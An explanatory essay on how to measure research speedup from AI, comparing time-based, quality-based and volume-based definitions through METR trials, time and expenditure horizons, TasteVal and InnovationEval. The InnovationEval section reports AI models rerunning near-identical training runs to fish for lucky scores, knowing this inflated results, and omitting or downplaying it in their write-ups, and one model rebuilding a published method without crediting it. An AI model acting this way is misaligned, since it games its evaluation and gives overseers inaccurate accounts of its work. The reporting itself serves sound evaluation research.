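# How to define research speedup from AI: time, quality, volume or validated findings

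## What a speedup figure compares

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now use AI systems for much of their work, including writing code, running experiments and drafting papers. The *speedup*, or *uplift*, from AI is the factor by which it improves a stated measure of research, compared with the same people working without it. If the measure is hours per task, a speedup of 3 means the task takes a third of the hours. Forecasters use these factors to estimate how soon AI will advance, and people worried about its dangers use them to assess whether safety research can keep pace with work on making AI powerful. The factor depends heavily on the measure, but people often quote it without saying which measure they used.

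In a survey from early 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked technical workers how much AI tools had changed the speed of their work and, separately, its value. The median answer was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on how the question was worded. These answers need not conflict, because AI makes it quick to do some tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. An interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build by hand counts as days saved, even if the project hardly needed one.

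### Quantity, quality and time

Research output varies in quantity (how many papers, experiments or code changes), quality (how good each one is, and whether it is correct) and the time it takes. AI can change all three at once, so a single speedup factor makes sense only if whoever computes it fixes one thing and compares another. *Time to fixed quality* is the time needed to reach a given standard without AI divided by the time needed to reach it with AI. *Quality in fixed time* compares how good the results are with and without AI, given the same hours or budget.

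Other definitions count products over a period. *Output volume* is the number of papers, experiments, code changes or other products, whatever their quality. It is the easiest figure to collect. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The *rate of validated findings* counts only results that have passed a stated check, such as replication, expert review or a test on data the researchers kept back.

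Output volume and validated findings can give completely different counts for the same work. Clark's *Import AI 467*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, describes an experiment in which AI agents tackled the questions behind two unpublished papers and wrote up their answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, so the agents had produced two papers but no validated findings.

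*Value uplift* is the factor by which AI increases the value of a person's work, allowing for changes in which tasks they do. METR's lower figures are estimates of value uplift. The period is fixed but the tasks can change, which is why the dashboard adds so little.

### One pair of curves, two readings

Time to fixed quality and quality in fixed time can look like separate facts about a tool. They are two readings of one graph. Put hours of work on the horizontal axis and the quality of the result so far on the vertical axis, from 0 for nothing to 1 for work as good as it can be. Suppose that a researcher working alone reaches, after t hours, a quality of

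1 − exp(−t/10)

and that an AI system working on the same task reaches

0.6 × (1 − exp(−t)).

The numbers are illustrative. Both curves climb quickly at first and then flatten, because later hours go into smaller improvements. The AI's curve starts out six times as steep as the researcher's but levels off at 0.6, while the researcher's continues toward 1.

To find the time to quality 0.5, set each expression equal to 0.5 and solve for t. For the researcher, exp(−t/10) must equal 0.5, so t is 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 hours. For the AI, 1 − exp(−t) must equal 0.5/0.6, so exp(−t) is 1/6 and t is ln 6, or 1.8 hours. The speedup is 3.9. The researcher reaches a quality of 0.7 in 12 hours, but the AI never reaches it, so there is no speedup to report for that target.

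A comparison can also hold the hours fixed and measure quality. After 2 hours, the researcher's work has a quality of 0.18 and the AI's has 0.52, which is 2.9 times as high. After 20 hours, the researcher's work has reached 0.86 and the AI's 0.60, or 0.7 times the researcher's quality. The curves cross at about 9.2 hours, after which the researcher's work is better.

| What stays fixed | Researcher | AI | Ratio in the AI's favour |
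|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 0.1 | 1.1 hours | 0.2 hours | 5.8 |
| Quality 0.3 | 3.6 hours | 0.7 hours | 5.1 |
| Quality 0.5 | 6.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 3.9 |
| Quality 0.59 | 8.9 hours | 4.1 hours | 2.2 |
| Quality 0.7 | 12.0 hours | never | none |
| Half an hour | quality 0.05 | quality 0.24 | 4.8 |
| 2 hours | quality 0.18 | quality 0.52 | 2.9 |
| 5 hours | quality 0.39 | quality 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 20 hours | quality 0.86 | quality 0.60 | 0.7 |

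The fixed-quality rows come from comparing the curves along a horizontal line, and the fixed-hours rows from comparing them along a vertical one. Depending on the row chosen, the same results can support an impressive figure of nearly 6 or a dismissive one of 0.7.

Few researchers would stop at the AI's quality ceiling. If the researcher takes over the AI's draft at quality 0.5 and improves it at the pace of their own curve, the work reaches 0.7 after 1.8 + 5.1 = 6.9 hours instead of 12, a speedup of 1.7. This probably overstates the speedup, because it assumes the researcher needs no time to get familiar with the draft.

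People who benchmark optimisation algorithms (programs that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function) call the horizontal reading *fixed-target* and the vertical one *fixed-budget*. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), a guide to measuring performance on the benchmarking platform of that name, uses these terms and argues that fixed-target is better, because only a comparison of times supports a statement such as "seven times faster". Twice the time means the same thing everywhere, whereas nobody knows in advance how much harder it is to reach a score that is twice as good.

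In the worked example, suppose a harsher grader squares every mark, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25. The ranking of the work does not change. The researcher still needs 6.9 hours to reach the standard now marked 0.25 and the AI still needs 1.8, so the speedup is still 3.9. But the AI's score advantage at 2 hours rises from 2.9 times to 8.2 times, only because the marking scheme changed.

Fixed-target measures are also hard to apply to the AI that never reaches 0.7. Hansen and colleagues treat the time to an unreached target as undefined, with the hours already spent as a lower bound. One of their remedies is to restart the algorithm until a run succeeds and include the time spent on failed runs in the total. This works if runs fail by chance, but not if every run stops at 0.6.

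Somebody also has to choose the target. In their other COCO paper of that year, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) think the benchmark's designer should do this, because readers would otherwise have to work out what a raw quality score means. For research, the target is harder to choose and to enforce. An optimisation program can read its score after every step, but researchers have no such score for a half-finished study. The hours spent checking and the errors that checking misses both change every ratio in the table.

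### Safety research and capabilities research

Much of the interest in speedup figures comes from comparing two kinds of work. *Capabilities research* aims to make AI systems able to do more, or do it more cheaply. *Safety research* aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to show whether they do. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI regulation, Gan (2026) counts training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods as capabilities research. Gan's safety research includes alignment (trying to give models the aims their developers intended), testing, and interpretability (studying a model's inner workings). A company has to divide its chips between the two.

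The border between safety research and capabilities research is not sharp. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) urged safety researchers to improve the "safety-capabilities ratio" while denying that the two kinds of research are at odds. *Safetywashing* (2024) pointed out that many safety properties are so closely tied to general capability that a developer can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. It uses the term "differential safety progress" only for advances in safety relative to overall capabilities. Anyone who compares speedups in the two fields therefore has to decide first which projects belong to each.

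Safety is still the much smaller field, at least in published work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. These shares measure only the volume of output.

The relative pace of safety and capabilities research matters because safety research has to be ready before the systems that need it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), on the competition to build artificial general intelligence, argues that faster development shortens the time AI spends at each level of capability, so researchers make less safety progress before the next level arrives. On this view, safety progress should be measured per step of capability, because progress per month can mislead. Suppose AI multiplies the pace of capabilities research by 3 and the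 pace of safety research by 2. Safety researchers then do twice as much work per month as they used to, but only two thirds as much per level of capability. The ratio of the two speedups shows this loss, but it means little unless both use the same definition.

Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, describes the same contest as a pair of feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI does more of the research that improves AI further. In the safety loop, people use AI labour they can trust to strengthen safeguards, which let them use more capable AI without losing control of it. Carlsmith expects disaster if safety work cannot benefit from AI labour "in a comparable way", at least where the safety problem is fairly hard and nobody holds capabilities back for long.

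Some of the people doing the research share the worry. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Clark reprints the text, in which the signatories see a real risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support work on the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. Anthropic also wants the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, so that alignment research can "keep up".

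A slowdown improves safety only if safety research reduces risk during the extra months. In Gan's main scenario, the monthly risk of losing control of the most advanced model starts at about 57 times a regulator's limit, so safety research must halve the risk 5.8 times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so meeting the limit takes at least about 17 months. The scenario allows a total delay of at most 30 months. If safety research were half as productive, the company would need at least about 34 months and could not meet both limits. The inputs are one forecasting group's judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk.

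It is also not known how much AI raises that productivity. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, find it unclear whether the gains differ between safety teams and other teams, but suspect that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. Similarly, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that capabilities researchers can usually test a model directly for the property they want, while alignment researchers have to infer it from proxies.

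## Time to reach a fixed quality

One argument for measuring speedup in time is that hours, unlike quality scores, mean the same thing in every field, so people can compare speedups across fields. If AI cuts a capabilities research job from ten hours to five and a safety research job from forty to twenty, the speedup is 2 in both, and nobody has to compare training runs with interpretability results. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a common unit, the hours an engineer in 2022 would have needed without AI. It estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter would have taken 80 hours. If someone with a coding agent builds one in four hours, the speedup is 20.

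Measuring speedup in time also suits people with deadlines. Gan's regulator, who can delay a model by at most 30 months, needs to know when the safety work will be good enough. If that work would take 40 months without AI, and AI gives a speedup of 2 on all of it, it will take 20 months. The regulator couldn't work out that date just from knowing that researchers now write twice as many papers.

Measuring time also guards against inflated output counts. AI may write wordier code or split one change into several, so counts of lines or changes can rise while the work stays the same. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, therefore had developers define their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI on them, and timed each task.

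### METR's 2025 trial

The trial, which Becker and colleagues ran at METR, tested the AI tools of February to June 2025, so its result is now dated. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that they wanted to do on large open-source projects. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

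The quality standard was each project's own. Developers submitted their finished code, usually for another developer to review, and made any changes the reviewer wanted before merging it into the project's official code. The recorded time included those changes. Developers reported their own hours, but this seems not to have distorted the result. Where METR could compare the reports with screen recordings, the result was nearly the same with either.

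The developers completed 246 tasks, of about two hours each, and took 19% longer when they could use AI. Becker and colleagues report the percentage change in time, S, which converts to a speedup of 1/(1 + S), here 0.84. The raw averages were further apart, at 34%, but by the developers' own forecasts the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. The 19% comes from a regression that allows for this:

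log T = a + b × AI + d × log F

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. For two tasks with the same forecast, exp(b) is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. METR has since summarised the gap between belief and measurement as 40 percentage points. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, but they misjudged AI's effect on the total time. That is a reason to distrust survey answers such as the median of 3x from early 2026, although the 40-point gap can't simply be subtracted from them, because both the tools and the users have changed.

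The slowdown was partly due to the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. They also knew these projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. Most developers kept using Cursor after the trial, perhaps because some found the work less tiring with AI, a benefit that completion time does not measure.

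### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and called them an unreliable signal.

| | Change in time with AI | Speedup | 95% interval for the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
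| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

METR thinks the true speedup was probably higher than these estimates, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to stay out of the trial. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, because the coin flip might rule out AI. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

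One missing task can change the measured speedup substantially. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the measured speedup is exactly 1. The method of averaging also affects the result. A regression on logarithms, like the one in the first trial, gives every task equal weight regardless of length, so it would estimate a speedup of only about 1.26 for all ten tasks.

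Running several AI agents at once made tasks harder to time. Developers told METR that they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the quality standard was not quite fixed.

Studies can avoid these refusals by letting everyone use AI. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests comparing people who use one model with people who use its successor. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them all eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning program (one that further trains an existing model) run faster. Those with Fable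 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

That is a clean example of time to fixed quality, partly because a stopwatch can measure the quality of the result. But the 1.8x figure is new AI's speedup over older AI. The speedup over no AI would be 1.8 times the speedup from Opus 4.6 on the same task, which can't be estimated from the pilot's two groups.

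### Clock time and human hours

The pilot counted hours of active human work. Until recently, counting elapsed time instead would have made little difference, because the two increase together when a person works alone. Agents that run unattended add to elapsed time without adding to human hours.

Suppose a study takes a researcher nine hours without AI. With an agent, the researcher spends half an hour writing instructions, leaves the agent to run for six hours, and spends an hour checking the result. If the researcher has four such studies, they can start four agents one after another, check each result when it is ready, and finish the last after 10.5 hours.

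| What the clock measures | Without AI | With agents | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time for one study | 9 hours | 7.5 hours | 1.2 |
| Clock time for four studies | 36 hours | 10.5 hours | 3.4 |
| Human hours per study | 9 hours | 1.5 hours | 6.0 |

All three figures describe the same agents doing the same work to the same standard. Someone waiting for one particular result gets it 1.2 times as fast, while a manager deciding how many people to hire might reasonably use the figure of 6.

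METR (2026) tried to estimate the human-hours figure from real work, using 5,305 transcripts in which seven of its technical staff worked with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated the time each person spent by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if several agents were running. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The ratio of that estimate to the time spent with AI ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio kept more than two agents busy on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

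METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on how much faster the staff worked. The language model tended to guess longer times than people did, and staff chose to use the agent where they expected it to help. The speedup over a whole day is also smaller when only part of the work gets faster. If someone works four times as fast during four hours of coding and then sits in meetings for four hours, the day's speedup is 2.5. The window method can miss some of the time spent checking, because a researcher who reads an agent's output for half an hour without typing may add nothing to the count.

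A defender of time to fixed quality can answer that the definition still works if people state which kind of time they measure, and that for a deadline they should measure clock time. I think trials also need to let people work as they normally do. METR notes that its first trial had developers complete tasks one at a time, which may understate how much AI helps someone who runs several agents at once.

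### Who sets the bar

The time to reach a fixed quality also depends on how that quality is judged. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the first trial's projects and let it work alone. Its attempts passed the original human programmers' automatic tests 38% of the time. The researchers then read 15 of the submissions and found none that the project could merge as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong.

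The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours (78 minutes) on these tasks. If the code only has to pass the tests, a successful attempt needs no further human work, and the speedup in human hours is very large. If the code has to be fit to merge, METR estimates that even the submissions that passed needed another 26 minutes of repairs. The speedup is then at most about 3, before counting any time spent instructing the agent and reading its code. Over all 15 submissions, repairs average 42 minutes, which lowers the maximum to 1.9. METR describes the repair times as very rough, but the choice of quality standard clearly affects the result more than any plausible error in them.

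In a larger comparison, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real software problems and grades the answers automatically. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each solution. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written solutions that their projects had already merged, so METR scored the AI relative to that rate. Even with this adjustment, about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests would not have been merged. Success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automatic grader.

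METR does not conclude that AI cannot meet the maintainers' standard, because the AI had only one attempt at each problem and could not respond to a reviewer, as human contributors normally do, and the newest model dated from 2025. But the result shows that a study may stop timing too early if it measures work only until the tests pass. The 68% figure is also a problem for the definition, because it means that the quality standard can change even when the project and the code stay the same.

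Defenders can fairly reply that every definition except raw volume needs a quality standard, and that this one at least requires people to state it. But needing a standard weakens the claim that ratios of hours are comparable across fields. If one field measures time until a test passes and another measures time until an expert approves, their ratios measure different things even though both are calculated from hours.

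### Why a time horizon is not a speedup

METR also publishes a figure in hours called the *time horizon*, which people often mistake for a measure of speed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given probability. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

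In a January 2026 note, a researcher who co-wrote METR's original time-horizon paper explains why research does not necessarily go four times as fast when the horizon grows from two hours to eight. The speedup depends on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves, and the horizon includes none of that time. Two agents with the same horizon can save very different amounts of time if one produces work that is easier to check. Doubling the horizon also does not halve the human work, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

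The note adds that some tasks are worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon is a poor guide to that level of reliability. The 50% is also easy to misread as the agent's chance of success on each task. An agent using GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

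The tasks also differ from ordinary research. They are self-contained, so METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer rather than someone who knows the project. The developers in the 2025 trial, by contrast, knew their projects very well. The horizon also varies by kind of work. METR found it 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

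Another problem with reading multiples of the horizon as multiples of anything else is that difficulty for AI does not rise steadily with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. There are also few measured times for long tasks. In the January 2026 version of the task set, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

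### Work that misses the bar or clears it easily

If AI work never reaches the required quality, there is no time to put in the ratio, as with the AI whose curve levels off at 0.6. The agent in METR's 2025 comparison never reached the quality needed for merging. The usual solution is to time a person using AI, who can discard the AI's work and finish by hand. One developer in the first trial wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted everything and wrote the code unaided. That hour rightly counted against AI, and the ratio remained defined.

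Time to a fixed quality can be measured only if the person reaches that quality. Developers in the first trial dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard, so those tasks have no completion time. The time without AI can also be missing, if nobody manages the task unaided. In that case, Hansen and colleagues use the hours already spent as a lower bound. For example, if a researcher gives up after 40 hours without AI and finishes in eight with it, the speedup is at least 5. Ignoring failed attempts biases the estimate. METR's human times for its time-horizon tasks come from successful attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%.

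Time to reach a fixed quality can understate the speedup when work easily clears the bar, because the measure gives no credit for the extra quality. In the first trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. This difference could be due to chance, and more code is not necessarily better, but some developers said AI led them to do things they would otherwise have skipped. If that extra work was valuable, a speedup of 0.84 is too low.

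Time to reach a fixed quality does not count quality above the bar. One answer is to raise the bar, or to report times for several bars, so that better work shows up as a speedup at the higher ones. Another is that the extra quality often has no use. If a safety test has to detect a particular fault before a model's release, adding excellent documentation to the test does not bring the release closer. This argument is convincing for results that someone can specify in advance, but much less so for exploratory research, where the most valuable outcome may be a finding that nobody thought to set a bar for.

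## Quality reached in a fixed time

Measuring quality in a fixed time gives every attempt a score, even one that goes badly. Suppose five researchers each have eight hours to make a program run faster. Two reach the target speed, after four and six hours, and the other three don't reach it. If the study measures time to a fixed quality, it has two completion times and three researchers known only to need more than eight hours. Measuring the program's speed at the end of the eight hours instead gives five scores that can be averaged. This method also suits exploratory research because nobody has to choose a target quality in advance.

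The definition also fits how research usually ends. Researchers stop when the conference deadline arrives or the money runs out, and seldom because the work has met a standard set at the start. A safety team that has three weeks before a model's release needs to know how good its tests can be in three weeks. Scores on a continuous scale also carry more information than a pass or a fail, so, as METR (2026) points out, a study needs fewer runs to tell two AI models apart.

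A fixed-time comparison still requires choosing which budget to equalise. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. Models and human experts both got 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within 120 hours of elapsed time. A run by the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123 including salary, enough to pay for 32 runs of the model.

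### Rankings that change with the budget

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, compared people and AI agents at several time budgets on seven research-engineering tasks with continuous scores. The human results came from 71 attempts by 61 experts. Agents scored higher than people at short time budgets and lower at long ones. Those agents are long obsolete, but a claim that AI does better work than people in a fixed time still means little unless the time is given.

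*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes the same pattern in terms of money, with returns to spending diminishing more steeply for agents than for people. Agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than a person or to be unable to do it at all. Even when an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it a second time adds little. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and the first run has already found most of them.

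### The expenditure horizon

METR has turned the crossing point into a measure called the *expenditure horizon*. Let H(x) be the improvement from x dollars of human work, and A(x) the improvement from x dollars spent on an agent. The horizon is the budget x > 0 at which A(x) = H(x). The agent produces more improvement than human work on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

In July 2026 METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. In two years, contributors had set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

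METR first estimated the cost of the human labor needed to cut training time by 1%. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records had taken about 140 hours and had cut training time by 9.8% in total, which is 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates for the six records were too low, so METR scaled all of the model's estimates up by 58%, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

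Six AI models then worked alone on the program that had set record 78, each with a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. The other four ranged from $600 to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest. At the human rate of $2,500 per 1% gain, this means Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% after spending $3,300. Its final program was about 1.5% faster than the one it started from, whereas $10,000 of human work would have produced a 4% gain.

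The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, as METR's own sensitivity check shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest assumed time the two models swap places. The assumption is also uncertain, because METR didn't count the roughly 500 hours that one of the two contributors reported spending over a year thinking and chatting about the contest. METR's estimate for everyone's work on all 82 records is only about 1,650 hours.

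The contest's maintainer also reviewed the improvements from the two strongest models and thought about 70% of the ideas were fit to merge. Those ideas accounted for a smaller share of the time saved, roughly 60% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. One of the rejected ideas was to stop training as soon as the program first reached the target score, a trick that would fail under slightly different conditions.

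An expenditure horizon measures an agent working alone, so it does not show how much AI speeds up researchers. METR expects a person who hands over the right parts of the work to do better than either could alone, although AI slowed people down in its 2025 trial. The horizon also exists only while the two curves cross. METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8, and in TasteVal the later Opus 5.5 did better than the best experts even with the full 40 hours of computing. If that becomes common at large budgets, agents will have no horizon.

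### InnovationEval

Making a training program run faster is a narrow kind of research. The research group Epoch AI set a broader task in InnovationEval, where AI agents had to invent a training method, implement it, run the experiments and write up the result. Epoch AI compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarised the early results in October.

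GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and some of its score came from practices outside the task's scope. When Epoch AI left those out and compared scores at similar training times, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

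Part of the fall from 35% to 15% comes from a change in what the comparison holds constant. A method can look better in a comparison that doesn't account for training time than in one that gives every method the same hours. "Quality in fixed time" is ambiguous here because "time" could mean the 3,000 hours the agent had for its research or the running time of the method it invented, which is what the adjustment concerned.

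The write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model during training) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own. Both write-ups explained at length mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which makes it less useful. A score at the end of a fixed budget doesn't include the time spent checking.

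Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the method, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. The change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three matched the original result, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out existing ideas as well as coming up with new ones.

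InnovationEval is strong evidence that these models could not match one good human result on this budget, but weaker evidence about how AI compares with typical researchers. Epoch AI chose a paper that had already succeeded, and nobody knows how many human teams with 3,000 hours of chip time would have found anything as good.

### Where zero lies

A share such as 15% depends on the point from which the gains start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing technique scores 50, the human method 60 and the AI's method 51.5. The AI has gained 1.5 points out of 10, or 15%. If the comparison had started from a weaker technique that scores 40, the AI would have gained 11.5 points out of 20, or 58%, with exactly the same method. In general, if the zero point is z, the ratio is

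(AI's score − z) / (human score − z)

and it moves toward 1 as z moves further below both scores.

Epoch AI's strong starting point makes sense for a test of innovation, because anyone can collect the first ten points by using what already exists. Jaffe and Sherburn instead set zero at a deliberately weak solution that they wrote for each task, and 1 at the best expert's score. That suits a benchmark that has to rank models from 2023 as well as current ones. Because the starting points differ, half the expert's score in TasteVal and half the human gain in InnovationEval are very different achievements.

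Equal gains in score can take very different amounts of work, even when everyone agrees on what counts as zero. In the NanoGPT contest, each 1% improvement cost roughly $200 of human work before record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards. Many of the early gains came from applying known techniques. In its history of the contest, METR (2026) cites record 12, which cut training time by 30% essentially by switching to a newly released programming tool. METR later estimated that an original change takes about eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one. An agent that gains 5% from the contest's first program has therefore achieved far less than one that gains 5% from a recent record, although their scores are the same.

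The choice of scale can affect trends too. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the same runs by final score relative to the expert's, after the full budget, and by a form of time to fixed quality that they call the *compute multiplier*. This is the chip hours an expert needs to reach a score, divided by the hours the model needs to reach it.

| Measure of the best models in TasteVal | Time to double | 95% interval |
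|---|---|---|
| Final score relative to the expert, 2023–2026 | 14.6 months | 8.4 to 29.8 months |
| Compute multiplier, before December 2025 | 14.0 months | 6.6 to 54 months |
| Compute multiplier, since December 2025 | 3.0 months | 1.7 to 5.0 months |

The two measures grew at about the same pace until December 2025. After that, the compute multiplier accelerated sharply, while the final scores showed no clear change. Diminishing returns can produce this gap. If each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to an expert's score, an expert who scores 1.0 needs three doublings, or eight times the compute, to reach 1.3. A model that improves from 1.0 to 1.3 would therefore raise its score by 30% but its compute multiplier eightfold.

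The two trends give forecasters very different inputs. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster one into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI development, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on their small, easily scored tasks carries over to research at the leading companies.

### The best of many runs

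Scores in machine learning vary by chance even when the method stays the same. Suppose a new method has no effect, and the scores of its runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will on average be 1.5 points too high, and the best of a hundred 2.5. A laboratory that reports only its best run will therefore report progress that does not exist, and the error grows when a larger budget allows more runs.

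In METR's NanoGPT runs, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to be making progress, but the gains disappeared when METR ran their final programs again. GPT-5.5, which made real progress, tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to the same few settings. Among 650 equally good variants, the luckiest would look about three standard deviations better than it is. To correct for this, METR took every solution reported as an improvement and ran it at least 40 more times.

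In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was luck. TasteVal reduces the effect of lucky results on the final score by showing the researcher scores on one set of data and calculating the final score on another.

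Taking the best of many runs is legitimate when the selected run really is better. If an agent writes ten programs and repeated timing shows that one of them is faster, the laboratory can keep that one and delete the rest. The comparison with a person is fair as long as all ten count toward the agent's budget.

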